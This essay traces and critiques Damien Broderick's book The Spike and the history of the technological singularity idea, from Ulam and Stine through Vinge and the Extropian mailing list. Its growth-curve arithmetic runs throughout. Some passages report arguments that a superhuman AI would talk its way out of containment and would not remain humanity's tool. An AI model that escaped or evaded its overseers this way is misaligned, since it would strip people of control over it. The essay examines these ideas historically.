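# Damien Broderick's "The Spike": accelerating change toward an unpredictable singularity

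## Where the idea of the Spike came from, up to 1997

*The Spike* is a popular science book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who published it in 1997 and revised it in 2001. Broderick argues that technological progress is accelerating, and that some time before 2050 a graph of it will turn almost straight up. He calls that moment the Spike, after the shape of the graph, and thinks nobody can predict what lies beyond it. Its main causes, he argues, include artificial intelligence that can improve itself and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods by placing individual atoms or molecules. Most other writers call the same event the technological singularity. Macmillan's page for the revised edition lists what might follow the Spike: machines more intelligent than people, food and building materials assembled from molecules, and people who live indefinitely, in repaired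 bodies or as minds copied into machines.

Broderick (1944–2025) was a novelist and critic who published his first stories in 1964 and wrote or edited some 74 books. His doctoral dissertation at Deakin University compared scientific, literary and science-fictional writing. In a Locus interview, *Damien Broderick* (2005), he recalled that the singularity attracted him as "a great SF trope but also probably true of the real world", and that he put *The Spike* together from a mass of material he had found on the Web. The book is therefore largely a survey of other people's forecasts. His training suited him to that work because he knew how to ask why a graph or a metaphor persuades, but it gave him no independent way to check whether a nanotechnologist's design would work. The book's technical case is therefore about as strong as its sources.

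### Curves and forerunners, 1958–1970

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found computer science and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's talk and temperament. Ulam does not give a date or mechanism for the singularity, mention intelligent machines, or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

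To a mathematician, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance because its value grows without limit. Whether technical progress could have such a point depends on how it grows. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Its curve gets steeper for ever, yet at every date it has a finite value and a finite slope, so it is never vertical. The picture changes if each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

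| Value | Year reached, doubling every ten years | Year reached, each doubling taking half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 32 | 50 | about 19.4 |

The dates in the last column approach year 20 but never pass it, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on add up to 20. Year 20 is a vertical asymptote, meaning that the curve rises without limit as it approaches that date. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the same distinction in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he points out that 2^t has a finite slope at every t, while 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity at t = 1. He adds that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is called hyper-exponential, but it has an asymptote only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If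 the doublings take 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ years and so on (10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), there is no date that the curve cannot pass.

A single technology seldom sustains exponential growth. It usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears a practical limit. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, based a startling forecast on this pattern in "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", a 1961 essay in the magazine *Analog*. Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* is an excerpt from that essay. Stine plotted the highest speed that people had reached. A horse managed about 30 miles an hour, ships reached about 40 by 1800, and trains went from 10 in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aircraft started at 30 in 1903 and passed twice the speed of sound in the 1950s, and then rockets took over. Each type of vehicle levelled off, but each new one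 began another climb, and the curve across all of them kept getting steeper. By Stine's account, US Air Force officers used such a curve in 1953 to predict that a craft would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when Sputnik flew.

Stine then plotted the curve on semi-logarithmic paper, where exponential growth makes a straight line. His line still bent upwards, so speed was growing faster than exponentially. He followed it to its asymptote, which gave crewed vehicles near-infinite speed by 1982. Extending other trends in the same way, he projected that by 1981 one person would command as much energy as the sun gives out, and that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents. He wrote that every trend curve would go asymptotic before 2000.

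Broderick criticized this in the 1997 edition, in a passage he posted to an email list that October. He called the curves "totally bogus", lines drawn through four or five unrelated histories. Athletes break records every year, he noted, but it does not follow that someone will one day run a mile in a tenth of a second. (He also used "asymptote" for the rising curve itself; strictly, it is the vertical line the curve approaches.) Broderick then asked whether Stine's failure makes the Spike a mirage and answered "Perhaps not", arguing that many real trends are under way and will not stop. This reply is weak, because Stine had real trends too, and an early forecasting success with Sputnik. Stine had also admitted that a trend curve does not show how the predicted thing will come about, which is a more serious problem than his wrong dates.

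Stine's much milder sequel, "Science Fiction Is Still Too Conservative!", appeared in *Analog* in January 1985 according to Author Wars' *State of the Art* entry, though Broderick's 1997 text gives 1986. Stine never recanted his old forecasts, and when Broderick asked him about them in 1996, he repeated the sequel's title. Broderick, reporting this on 2 December 1996, called the forecasts "absurd hyper-predictions", but allowed that parts of a plausible future might resemble them after another 50 or 100 years. He was answering Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, who had recommended Stine's original essay both as an early source for the singularity idea and as a warning against naive extrapolation. Stine had expected population growth to continue without levelling off, but Sullivan pointed out that it already had levelled off in many countries.

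I. J. Good, a British mathematician, supplied the kind of mechanism that Stine lacked. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000, and that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

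Good's argument does not rely on a trend line, so Stine's failure does not count against it. Its weakness is that a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new one will be, and the gains might shrink. Walsh points out that if each generation adds only half as much as the last, the system will never more than double its intelligence, even if the improvements continue forever.

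Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, brought the idea of acceleration to a mass readership. He coined the term "future shock" in a magazine article in 1965 and spent five years on the book of that name, according to Kirkus Reviews (1970). The term means the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. Toffler used much the same record of rising speeds as Stine, but he explained the rise by saying that technology "feeds on itself", because each invention makes further ones possible. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) identifies this as a positive feedback loop, and notes that Toffler called technology "a" major force behind the acceleration, not the only one. Toffler wrote about how people cope with the pace of change and expected it to overwhelm them, whereas Good expected machines to take over the inventing.

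### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, brought these strands together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993, and it is the source on which Broderick's book most depends. Its central claim is that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Vinge sees four ways there:

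- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge bases his timing mainly on its steady improvement over several decades. A friend had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years, so he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

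Vinge quotes both Ulam and Good but disagrees with parts of what he quotes. He thinks von Neumann, whose ideas Ulam was reporting, still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the creation of superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also thinks Good described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not its worst consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's singularity therefore has one definite cause, while Broderick would later include the accelerating progress of technology as a whole.

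The claim that the future is opaque rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals, and our models of the world would then fail. Vinge calls a human-like mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from human minds in kind as well as speed, and he thinks the best guesses about the world after the singularity must start from it.

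Vinge's other evidence is the experience of science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully and met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now the unknowable seemed close. Their testimony suggests that the future is hard to imagine, but it doesn't prove that nobody can predict it, and Vinge admits that he has "only analogies to point to" for the period after the singularity.

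He describes what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware would then stop improving early in the 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress, and no machine would ever wake up. But if the singularity is possible, he thinks it will happen, because every advance in automation brings an advantage that some competitor will take. He doubts that anyone could contain the result. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

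Much of the rest of the paper is about what Vinge calls intelligence amplification, which includes computer networks and close links between people and computers. He expects it to be easier than pure AI because it starts from brains that already work. He suggests projects such as chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He had hoped amplification would also be safer, but by the end he is unsure. One reader of his draft had warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". The paper closes with the best case Vinge can imagine, in which people become their own successors. Even then, he argues, a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might feel little kinship with the person it once was.

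### The Extropians and the name "Spike"

The Extropians argued more about Vinge's idea in the 1990s than anyone else. They were a transhumanist movement, which wanted to use technology to carry people beyond human limits. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, traces the movement to the philosopher Max More, who published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine with a friend in 1988. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. Members hoped for longer lives, machine intelligence and the transfer of human minds into more durable hardware. Most were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of them, admired their energy but disliked their indifference to people progress might leave behind.

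Broderick belonged to the mailing list while he was writing *The Spike*, and a public archive keeps many of the list's exchanges. Clemmensen (1997), a fellow member, recalled that a group on the list began in 1996 to discuss the singularity and related events that might happen within fifty years, so Broderick was working on the book while these discussions were going on.

Broderick introduced the name to the list on 1 December 1996. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenage member and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had remarked that a snappy name and a simple definition help an idea spread. Broderick replied that his forthcoming book on the singularity, about half written, was called *The Spike*. He wrote that he still used Vinge's term a good deal, but that his own was shorter and, he believed, easier for readers who were not physicists or mathematicians to grasp. He and his publisher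 hoped for a huge audience, and the word might catch on: "You heard it here first, folks". By the time of the Locus interview, his reasons had more to do with style. He found "Singularity" "kind of clunky" and "Spike" concise and visual. The new word also shifts the emphasis from the cause of the event, by which Vinge had defined it, to the shape of a graph.

Reed Books published the first edition in Australia in 1997 as *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. It was hard to get elsewhere. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Yudkowsky (1997) considered the book fine but wrong, and he still could not find an American seller that August. Forge published the revised and expanded edition in New York in 2001, with the subtitle *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*. Publishers Weekly's *The Spike* lists it at 384 pages and $24.95. Some bibliographies give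 the later subtitle to both editions.

Broderick later described *The Spike* as the first book-length treatment of the singularity. In his December 1996 post, he had said only that it would be one of the first books to bring these ideas to a general audience. Earlier books had covered parts of the subject. Vinge's list of sources includes Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), on nanotechnology, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), on robots and machine intelligence.

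## How the book argues for a near-vertical curve

Broderick never lists the premises of his argument. He builds it up through anecdotes, quotations and asides, and leaves the reader to assemble it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off.
2. A chain of such curves adds up to exponential growth.
3. Once AI can improve itself, each improvement takes less time than the last.
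4. The curve of progress then becomes almost vertical.
5. Nobody can predict what lies beyond that point.

### Chains of S-curves

*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), a selection from the revised edition, takes the first steps of its argument from a talk Vinge gave to computing professionals in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge began by conceding that exponential growth in any single process ends, and may even give way to collapse, as when an animal population outgrows its food supply. Successful technologies keep improving because they are "a superposition of saturating curves", so that as one component levels off, another drives further improvement. Vinge expected the trends in computing to continue for another three decades.

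If each technology improves performance 100-fold before it levels off, and a successor arrives every ten years, performance is 100 times the starting value after ten years, 10,000 times after twenty and a million times after thirty. That is one doubling about every eighteen months, which is also a common version of Moore's law, the observation that computing power keeps doubling every year or two. Growth is fast in the middle of each S-curve and slow at the changeovers, but over the long run it is exponential. It would become vertical only if successors arrived at shorter and shorter intervals.

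Some historical evidence suggests that technologies have grown faster than exponentially. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes 1975 work by Meyer and Vallée, who argued that power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting had all grown this way. They thought the growth was probably hyperbolic, following a curve like Walsh's 1/(1 − t), and that it consisted of smaller S-curves. This resembles Stine's work, except that Meyer and Vallée did not believe in infinite growth. They took the asymptote as a sign that the trend would have to break, either gently or in a catastrophe. Sandberg also cites counterevidence in Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the money invested, so even an exponentially growing research budget produces them at a constant rate.

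The pattern does not guarantee that a successor will appear. Broderick admits this in passing when he writes that someone is bound to take the next step in chip design, "assuming there is one and they can find it".

Broderick doesn't think exponential growth alone would produce a Spike. In June 1996 the US Air Force released a study, with more than 200 contributors, of six possible worlds in 2025. One of them, "Digital Cacophony", has exponential technological change and explosive economic growth. Broderick doesn't find it very bold, because it contains no truly discontinuous technology.

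### "Bogosity" and the prime numbers

Broderick is suspicious of fitted curves. He notes that the points on a graph of computing power are hardly independent, since competition pushes every chip maker to take the next small step. He also asks why the points fall so neatly on an exponential, and answers that it is "the next simplest curve to try after a straight line", which suggests that the neat fit may partly reflect the choice of curve.

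He expresses such doubts on a half-joking scale of "bogosity" that runs up to 10. The flat Earth theory scores 10 and cold fusion about 9, while evolution, relativity and quantum theory score zero. He gives parapsychology and near-term nanotechnology 5 each because he is agnostic about them. The rising curve of science toward a singularity also gets a 5, "for the moment", even though the book takes its title from that trend.

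Broderick offers the largest known prime numbers as evidence for Moore's law. A prime is a number divisible only by 1 and itself, and finding a very large one takes a great deal of computing. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), whose volunteers lend it spare computer time, has set every record since November 1996. It looks for Mersenne primes, which are one less than a power of two.

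The largest known prime had 909,526 digits in January 1998 and 2,098,960 in June 1999. Broderick, who credits the analysis to an aerospace engineer named Greg Jones, says this jump is equivalent to doubling the number every eleven seconds for sixteen months. The arithmetic is correct. The two primes are 2^3,021,377 − 1 and 2^6,972,593 − 1, so getting from the first to the second takes about 3.95 million doublings. GIMPS dates the discoveries to 27 January 1998 and 1 June 1999, 490 days apart, which works out to one doubling every 10.7 seconds.

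The figure is still misleading, because doubling a number adds only one binary digit to it. Someone who writes a 1 and then adds a zero every second multiplies the number by ten every second without writing any faster. Computing effort depends on the length of the number, which grew 2.3-fold. That comparison is more informative, though Broderick calls it "boring" and warns readers not to be misled by it.

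Jones also estimated a chance of nearly 80 percent that someone would find a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. GIMPS found one with more than four million digits on the 14th of that month, so the forecast was good. Broderick's further conclusion, that the trend was speeding up, was less accurate. The table combines dates from GIMPS with digit counts from Caldwell's *The Largest Known prime by Year*. Its last column shows the average time the number of digits took to double since the row above.

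| Record found | Digits | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 79 | – |
| September 1996 | 378,632 | 3.7 years |
| January 1998 | 909,526 | 1.1 years |
| June 1999 | 2,098,960 | 1.1 years |
| November 2001 | 4,053,946 | 2.6 years |
| August 2008 | 12,978,189 | 4.0 years |
| January 2016 | 22,338,618 | 9.4 years |
| October 2024 | 41,024,320 | 10.0 years |

The book went to press just after the fastest growth in the whole series of record primes. The Prime Pages' *How Fast are the Primes Growing?* explains why faster computer chips alone could not have sustained that pace. The work of finding a prime rises roughly with the cube of its number of digits, so doubling the digits takes about eight times the computing power, or three doublings. If power doubles every eighteen months, the digits should double every four and a half years. Much of the late-1990s burst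 therefore came from GIMPS, which had just begun to pool thousands of machines, and some probably came from luck, since Mersenne primes are irregularly spaced.

The prime record depends on how much money and effort people choose to spend, as well as on how good their computers are. GIMPS (2024) credits the current record, the first in nearly six years, to Luke Durant of San Jose, and Popular Science headlined its article *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*. Caldwell used to predict future records but has given up, and writes that the next prime will come from the current participants, "not the past".

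### Self-improving AI

The trend in computing is therefore not enough to produce a near-vertical curve. Broderick adds a human-level machine that takes charge of its own development, with its storage, connections and speed "doubling every eighteen months or much faster". At one doubling every eighteen months, such a machine would be a thousand times more capable after fifteen years. That is quick by historical standards but still ordinary exponential growth, so the argument depends on the doublings coming "much faster" than that.

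Growth should be faster than exponential because the machine's own thinking speed now sets the pace of design. If the first redesign takes eighteen months and doubles that speed, the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. As with the halving doubling times in the earlier table, infinitely many redesigns fit into a finite period, here three years. Even if each redesign took nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into fifteen years. But if each redesign were harder in proportion to the designer's greater ability, every one would take eighteen months. Only two would then fit into three years, and growth would remain exponential.

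In practice, redesigns would run into a minimum time, because chips need manufacturing and new programs need testing. If no redesign can take less than a week, a machine that starts with an eighteen-month redesign and halves the time at each step reaches the minimum after seven redesigns, in just under three years. Its ability then grows exponentially again, but doubles every week, increasing more than four million billion-fold in a year. On a graph marked in years, this would look like a vertical line. Broderick's "almost vertical" can therefore make sense without any quantity becoming infinite, provided that each redesign doubles the machine's ability. The gains might shrink instead, as Walsh's objection to Good showed.

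Sandberg gives a general condition for an asymptote. Suppose the stock of knowledge, X, grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly knowledge feeds its own growth. Growth is exponential if φ is 1 and slower than exponential if φ is less than 1. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. Small changes near the boundary matter a great deal. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a growth rate of X(1 + log X) gives very fast growth without an asymptote, but squaring the logarithm produces one. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on accelerating technology, told Moravec and Vinge that he found it hard to justify a φ above 1 theoretically.

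Even a model with an asymptote can leave people a good deal of time. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled a research community of humans and machines, starting from the point where machines are nearly as good as people at solving problems. In the model, money buys computing power, which enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper sooner. If the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years, growth becomes infinite in under five years with generous spending, about eleven years with a tenth of the money, and more than 21 years with a hundredth.

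The process might also stall. Yudkowsky was among the keenest advocates of building a "seed AI", his term for a program that can understand and rewrite its own design. Yet in *Singularity Analysis* he conceded that its progress could hit a bottleneck, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". He pointed to EURISKO, an earlier program that could not program new domains for itself. He called his claim that this would be the last bottleneck "just a guess", though he seriously doubted that a hybrid of human and AI would get stuck there.

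Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert on the Extropian list, supplied Broderick with the most detailed story of a takeoff. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), Clemmensen writes that technical progress is exponential most of the time, but occasionally an invention such as the printing press or the computer crosses a threshold and raises the growth rate. He says one threshold will allow its makers to produce the equivalent of further thresholds in rapid succession, changing the curve from exponential to hyper-exponential. He intends this only as an analogy, not even as a "non-rigorous mathematical model".

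He expected the last threshold to be software that combined people with computers. People would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions, and the computer would handle storage and calculation, so this would not require a breakthrough in AI. In a scenario that Broderick quotes, a student at MIT connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base at two in the morning and uses the combined system to improve the system itself. By six it is running on the whole Web, and by the close of trading the student controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

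Broderick also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who called this "wishful thinking" and noted that computers had been joining the Internet for years without any conspicuous takeoff. Hanson's objection works against the idea that connections alone would trigger a takeoff, but Clemmensen also required the right program, which perhaps nobody had written yet. Broderick similarly replies that the right mix might come together "perhaps tomorrow". Such a claim is hard to refute, because the lack of a takeoff on any given day never counts against it.

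Clemmensen's own account raises a greater difficulty. The new entity rewrites its software very quickly, but this phase ends within hours, when it has made the best possible use of every computer on the Internet. To go further, it must buy companies and order new machine tools, which Clemmensen thinks would take a human-level intelligence between a few days and three weeks. The fastest part of his curve is therefore an S-curve, and later progress depends on how quickly factories can work.

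### How steep the curve would be

Vinge was more cautious than Broderick about the shape of the graph. In remarks to Broderick in 1996, he called his version of the singularity "really quite limited". He thought it plausible that people would bring about superhuman intelligence in the near historical future, and that predicting what came after would differ in kind from earlier futurism. But he added, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." He had chosen the word "singularity" because it describes a place where a model of physical reality fails, and because things in or near some singularities in general relativity are unknowable. Broderick quoted these remarks in a post of 30 July 2001 and said that enthusiasts, himself included, were "taking the idea much farther than Vinge".

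Broderick expected an asymptote, while Vinge left the question open. Vinge's singularity could happen on a curve of any shape, as long as superhuman minds appeared. But Broderick isn't consistent about how literally he means his claim. He quotes with some sympathy Clemmensen's view that the hyper-exponential curve is "not actually a mathematical singularity", but rises so fast that there is no effective difference.

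That looser version is easier to defend. Sandberg lists nine meanings that writers have given to "technological singularity", and remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress in a finite time plausible. He does not reject a growth model just because it has an asymptote. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also have singularities, which physicists take to mark the limits of the theory. Similarly, an asymptote in a growth model suggests that some factor outside the model will become dominant before the predicted date.

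Sandberg had earlier distinguished three meanings, and Broderick adopted them:

- **Transcension:** people become more than human, by augmentation or by uploading (copying a mind into a computer), and turn into something entirely different and unknowable.
- **Inflexion Point:** progress as a whole follows one huge S-curve, and this is where it stops accelerating and begins to slow.
- **Prediction horizon**, or the Wall: after this date people can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens.

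These meanings do not all describe the same graph. At an Inflexion Point the curve is at its steepest and about to flatten, whereas a curve approaching a vertical asymptote keeps getting steeper, although someone living on the lower part of the curve could hardly tell which was coming. Clemmensen's singularity belongs with the Inflexion Point, because he predicts that soon afterwards "everything that can be known, will be known", and if knowledge has a ceiling, its growth must level off. A prediction horizon implies nothing about steepness. Sandberg thought Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it is so overwhelming that people use it to end a discussion, much as believers may appeal to the will of God.

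### Why prediction would fail

Clemmensen predicted that the singularity would come before 1 May 2006, but also argued that nobody should believe such predictions. He reasoned that technology advances exponentially or faster, so most of the necessary change will happen in the final year, and forecasting the date a decade ahead is therefore illogical. Broderick called the date "preposterous" but found the reasoning persuasive.

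The conclusion does not follow, because simple arithmetic gives the date a target will be reached long in advance, even though a quantity that doubles every year makes about half of its total growth in the final year. The forecaster doesn't need to know the target precisely. If computers double in power every eighteen months, machines a hundred times better than those of 1995 arrive in 2005, and machines a million times better arrive in about 2025. A ten-thousandfold mistake about how much computing the brain does would shift the date by only twenty years. Clemmensen would have done better to rely on his thresholds, since no trend shows when a student will write a missing piece of software.

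Broderick gives two separate reasons for thinking that foresight fails. The first is that nobody can guess what a researcher will invent ten years from now, let alone forty. He writes that extending a curve is "nothing but guesswork and faith". This problem is as old as technology. It gradually worsens as change speeds up, but it gives no reason to expect foresight to fail suddenly at a particular date. The second reason is Vinge's argument that minds greater than ours would do things we cannot model, which would apply even if such minds took a century to develop. Neither reason requires a near-vertical curve, since steepness mainly affects how much warning people get, so a reader can reject Broderick's graph and still accept that the future is unpredictable.

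Using trends to show that trends will fail also creates a tension, since Broderick says that the farther people project a trend, the less reliable it becomes. The position is not contradictory, because forecasters can sometimes calculate the limits of their own forecasts. Sandberg describes a model of supply and demand by Hamacher in which small errors grow exponentially, and their growth rate determines how far ahead anyone can predict. Hamacher can calculate that limit from equations, but Broderick is working from a trend that he rates at 5 for bogosity. If trends are untrustworthy over several decades, so is a forecast of when they will stop working. The wall could be much closer or much farther away than he thinks, or it might not exist.

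Broderick exempts established physics from most of this doubt. He gives relativity and quantum theory a zero for bogosity, "for this year, at any rate", and suggests that the laws of physics, perhaps along with game theory, may be the only lessons that still apply after the Spike. If they do, they limit the curve. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within a civilization's reach grows at most with the cube of time. Sandberg points out that anything that needs matter or energy can therefore, in the end, grow no faster than some power of time. Physics also limits how much information one kilogram of matter can store within a radius of a metre to about 10^43 bits. A one-kilogram computer that began with a terabyte of memory and doubled it every week would reach that limit in less than two years. Sandberg thinks it is less clear that growth in knowledge and culture is limited in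 this way, because they may not depend so heavily on physical resources.

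## How the Extropians received and disputed it, 1997–2001

On 12 August 1997 Yudkowsky posted his review of *The Spike* to the Extropian list. He called it "a fine book" and "Wrong, of course", though he thought "Wrong, but interesting and informative" was the best anyone could manage when writing about the future. He learned several things from it, including details of Utility Fog, a proposed swarm of microscopic robots that could link up to form almost any object. He also liked the distinction between Transcension, Inflexion Point and prediction horizon, and declared himself an advocate of Transcension.

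Yudkowsky was reviewing a book in which he appeared. The index, which Broderick posted in *SPIKE* (1997) three days after the review, lists him on pages 216 to 222, among others, and names many other list members. Clemmensen wrote that October that Broderick had made the list's discussion the core of the book and quoted many of its members at length. John K. Clark appears in it as "Pelagius". The day before Yudkowsky's review, Clark had recommended the book as the best popular account of nanotechnology since Drexler's. Such readers had reason to welcome the book, but they could also tell when Broderick had simplified their arguments.

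Two of Yudkowsky's four complaints concerned how he came across. Broderick had kept his dramatic conclusions but dropped most of the technical paragraphs that led up to them. Yudkowsky had also suggested tinkering with children's brains, which horrified Broderick, and after reading that section Yudkowsky spent a frantic day writing an essay on the ethics of it. He also found Broderick too judgemental at times, and worried that a sentence or two out of context made him sound "a little socialist". Sandberg, replying on 14 August, was undecided about altering brains. He mentioned that when pregnant rats took extra choline, a nutrient, their young did better at tests of spatial memory, and asked whether human mothers should take it too before anyone knew its full effects.

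Yudkowsky also disliked the tone. Broderick often acted shocked by the technologies he described, as the science writer Ed Regis did, and Yudkowsky thought Broderick had been on the list too long for the shock to be real. Broderick answered the next day that he had been writing about extreme technologies since Yudkowsky was "minus 17 years old", and that he had put on the shock for readers new to the subject. He had met some of them while promoting the book. A radio interviewer in Perth, for example, asked him what people would be wearing in 2050 after he told her that nanotechnology would destroy and remake the whole economy within 50 years, and that machines smarter than people would augment the brain.

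Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that Broderick was "still trying to write about Life After Singularity in human terms", which he considered a huge waste of time. He thought people could not work out what that life would be like, and should in any case leave the question to their future selves and concentrate on getting there. In a comment the following year, Broderick wrote that the Spike calls for "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue", and that people who put off the analysis because it seems frightening or silly will lose their chance to steer.

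The two men agreed more than this suggests, because Broderick was talking about the path to the Spike, which Yudkowsky also wanted people to study. But it is hard to choose a path without some idea of where it leads, and Yudkowsky had such an idea. In 1998 he wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, though he did not know whether it would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms. He still called it a good thing because he expected superintelligent minds to be better than people at finding out what is good and acting on it. His whole position depended on this prediction about life after the singularity, so people who did not share his allegiance had good reason to examine that prediction in advance.

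### The 1998 discussion

Conversations about the singularity tended to wander, and the economist Robin Hanson tried to organize a more critical one. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, including Broderick, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Good, Drexler and Moravec were among those who did not. Vinge replied to the thirteen, and an open debate ran on the Extropian list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Most members of the list took no part, so the results record the views of a few articulate people.

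In part of his comment, Broderick worried that belief in the Spike resembled religion. He put the Spike around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and admitted that this was "a profoundly suspect suggestion", since prophets had often announced the End Time. He asked whether hope for the Spike was a cargo-cult delusion that relied on a machine for salvation. He also quoted Sandberg's warning about using the singularity to end a discussion. Sandberg added that anyone who sees the singularity as destiny is likely to feel helpless before it. Hanson repeated the warning in his own comment and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what would come after the singularity.

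Much of the rest of Broderick's comment defends very long life. He asked people who said that life is sweet only because it ends whether freedom requires a slave underclass, or whether the healthy are happy only because somebody else might die in agony. He wrote that people now spend a quarter of a century learning to be human and lose at least as long to failing health, so few take up the violin or a new language in middle age. Without that decline, ordinary people would keep learning. Some would waste the extra time or choose to die, and he thought others must respect that.

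Vinge agreed with this defence, but added that to live for a million years he would have to become something much greater than he was. This poses a difficulty for Broderick, who thought that little besides physics and game theory might still apply after the Spike, yet described people there filling their time with science and the arts. Broderick's case for long life is strongest for the first few centuries, while human motives still apply, and that part of it does not depend on the Spike.

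### Could anyone understand what came next?

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, pointed out that "singularity" could refer to at least three things, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. It was therefore unclear whether the term would apply if progress shot upward and superintelligence appeared, but people could still predict what came next. He was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold. It implies that knowledge of the post-singularity world is impossible to get, which is a much stronger claim than that people have little of it now. If it were true, nobody would have reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what present actions would lead to.

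Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behavior. He also suggested that a superintelligence would have its creators' values and would arrange matter to realize them as fully as possible. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first one was built, and work out the world each would produce. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to make as many park benches as possible, although he could hardly imagine why anyone would build it. He allowed that a superintelligence's creators might give it the wrong values by accident, in which case a list of their own values would not help predict the future.

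Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas human language and logic are general enough for people to follow almost anything explained in sufficient detail. He added that groups already manage systems that no single member understands. He saw the future as "a fog of possibilities" that thickened with distance, not a wall. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, pointed out that a butterfly has no notion of what people think about, yet correctly treats them as large animals to avoid. People might likewise predict some of what a superhuman mind did while missing nearly everything it thought.

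Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a creature whose conscious self was not much deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because it unconsciously coordinated vast amounts of information. He was ready to defend the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

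### Would progress run away?

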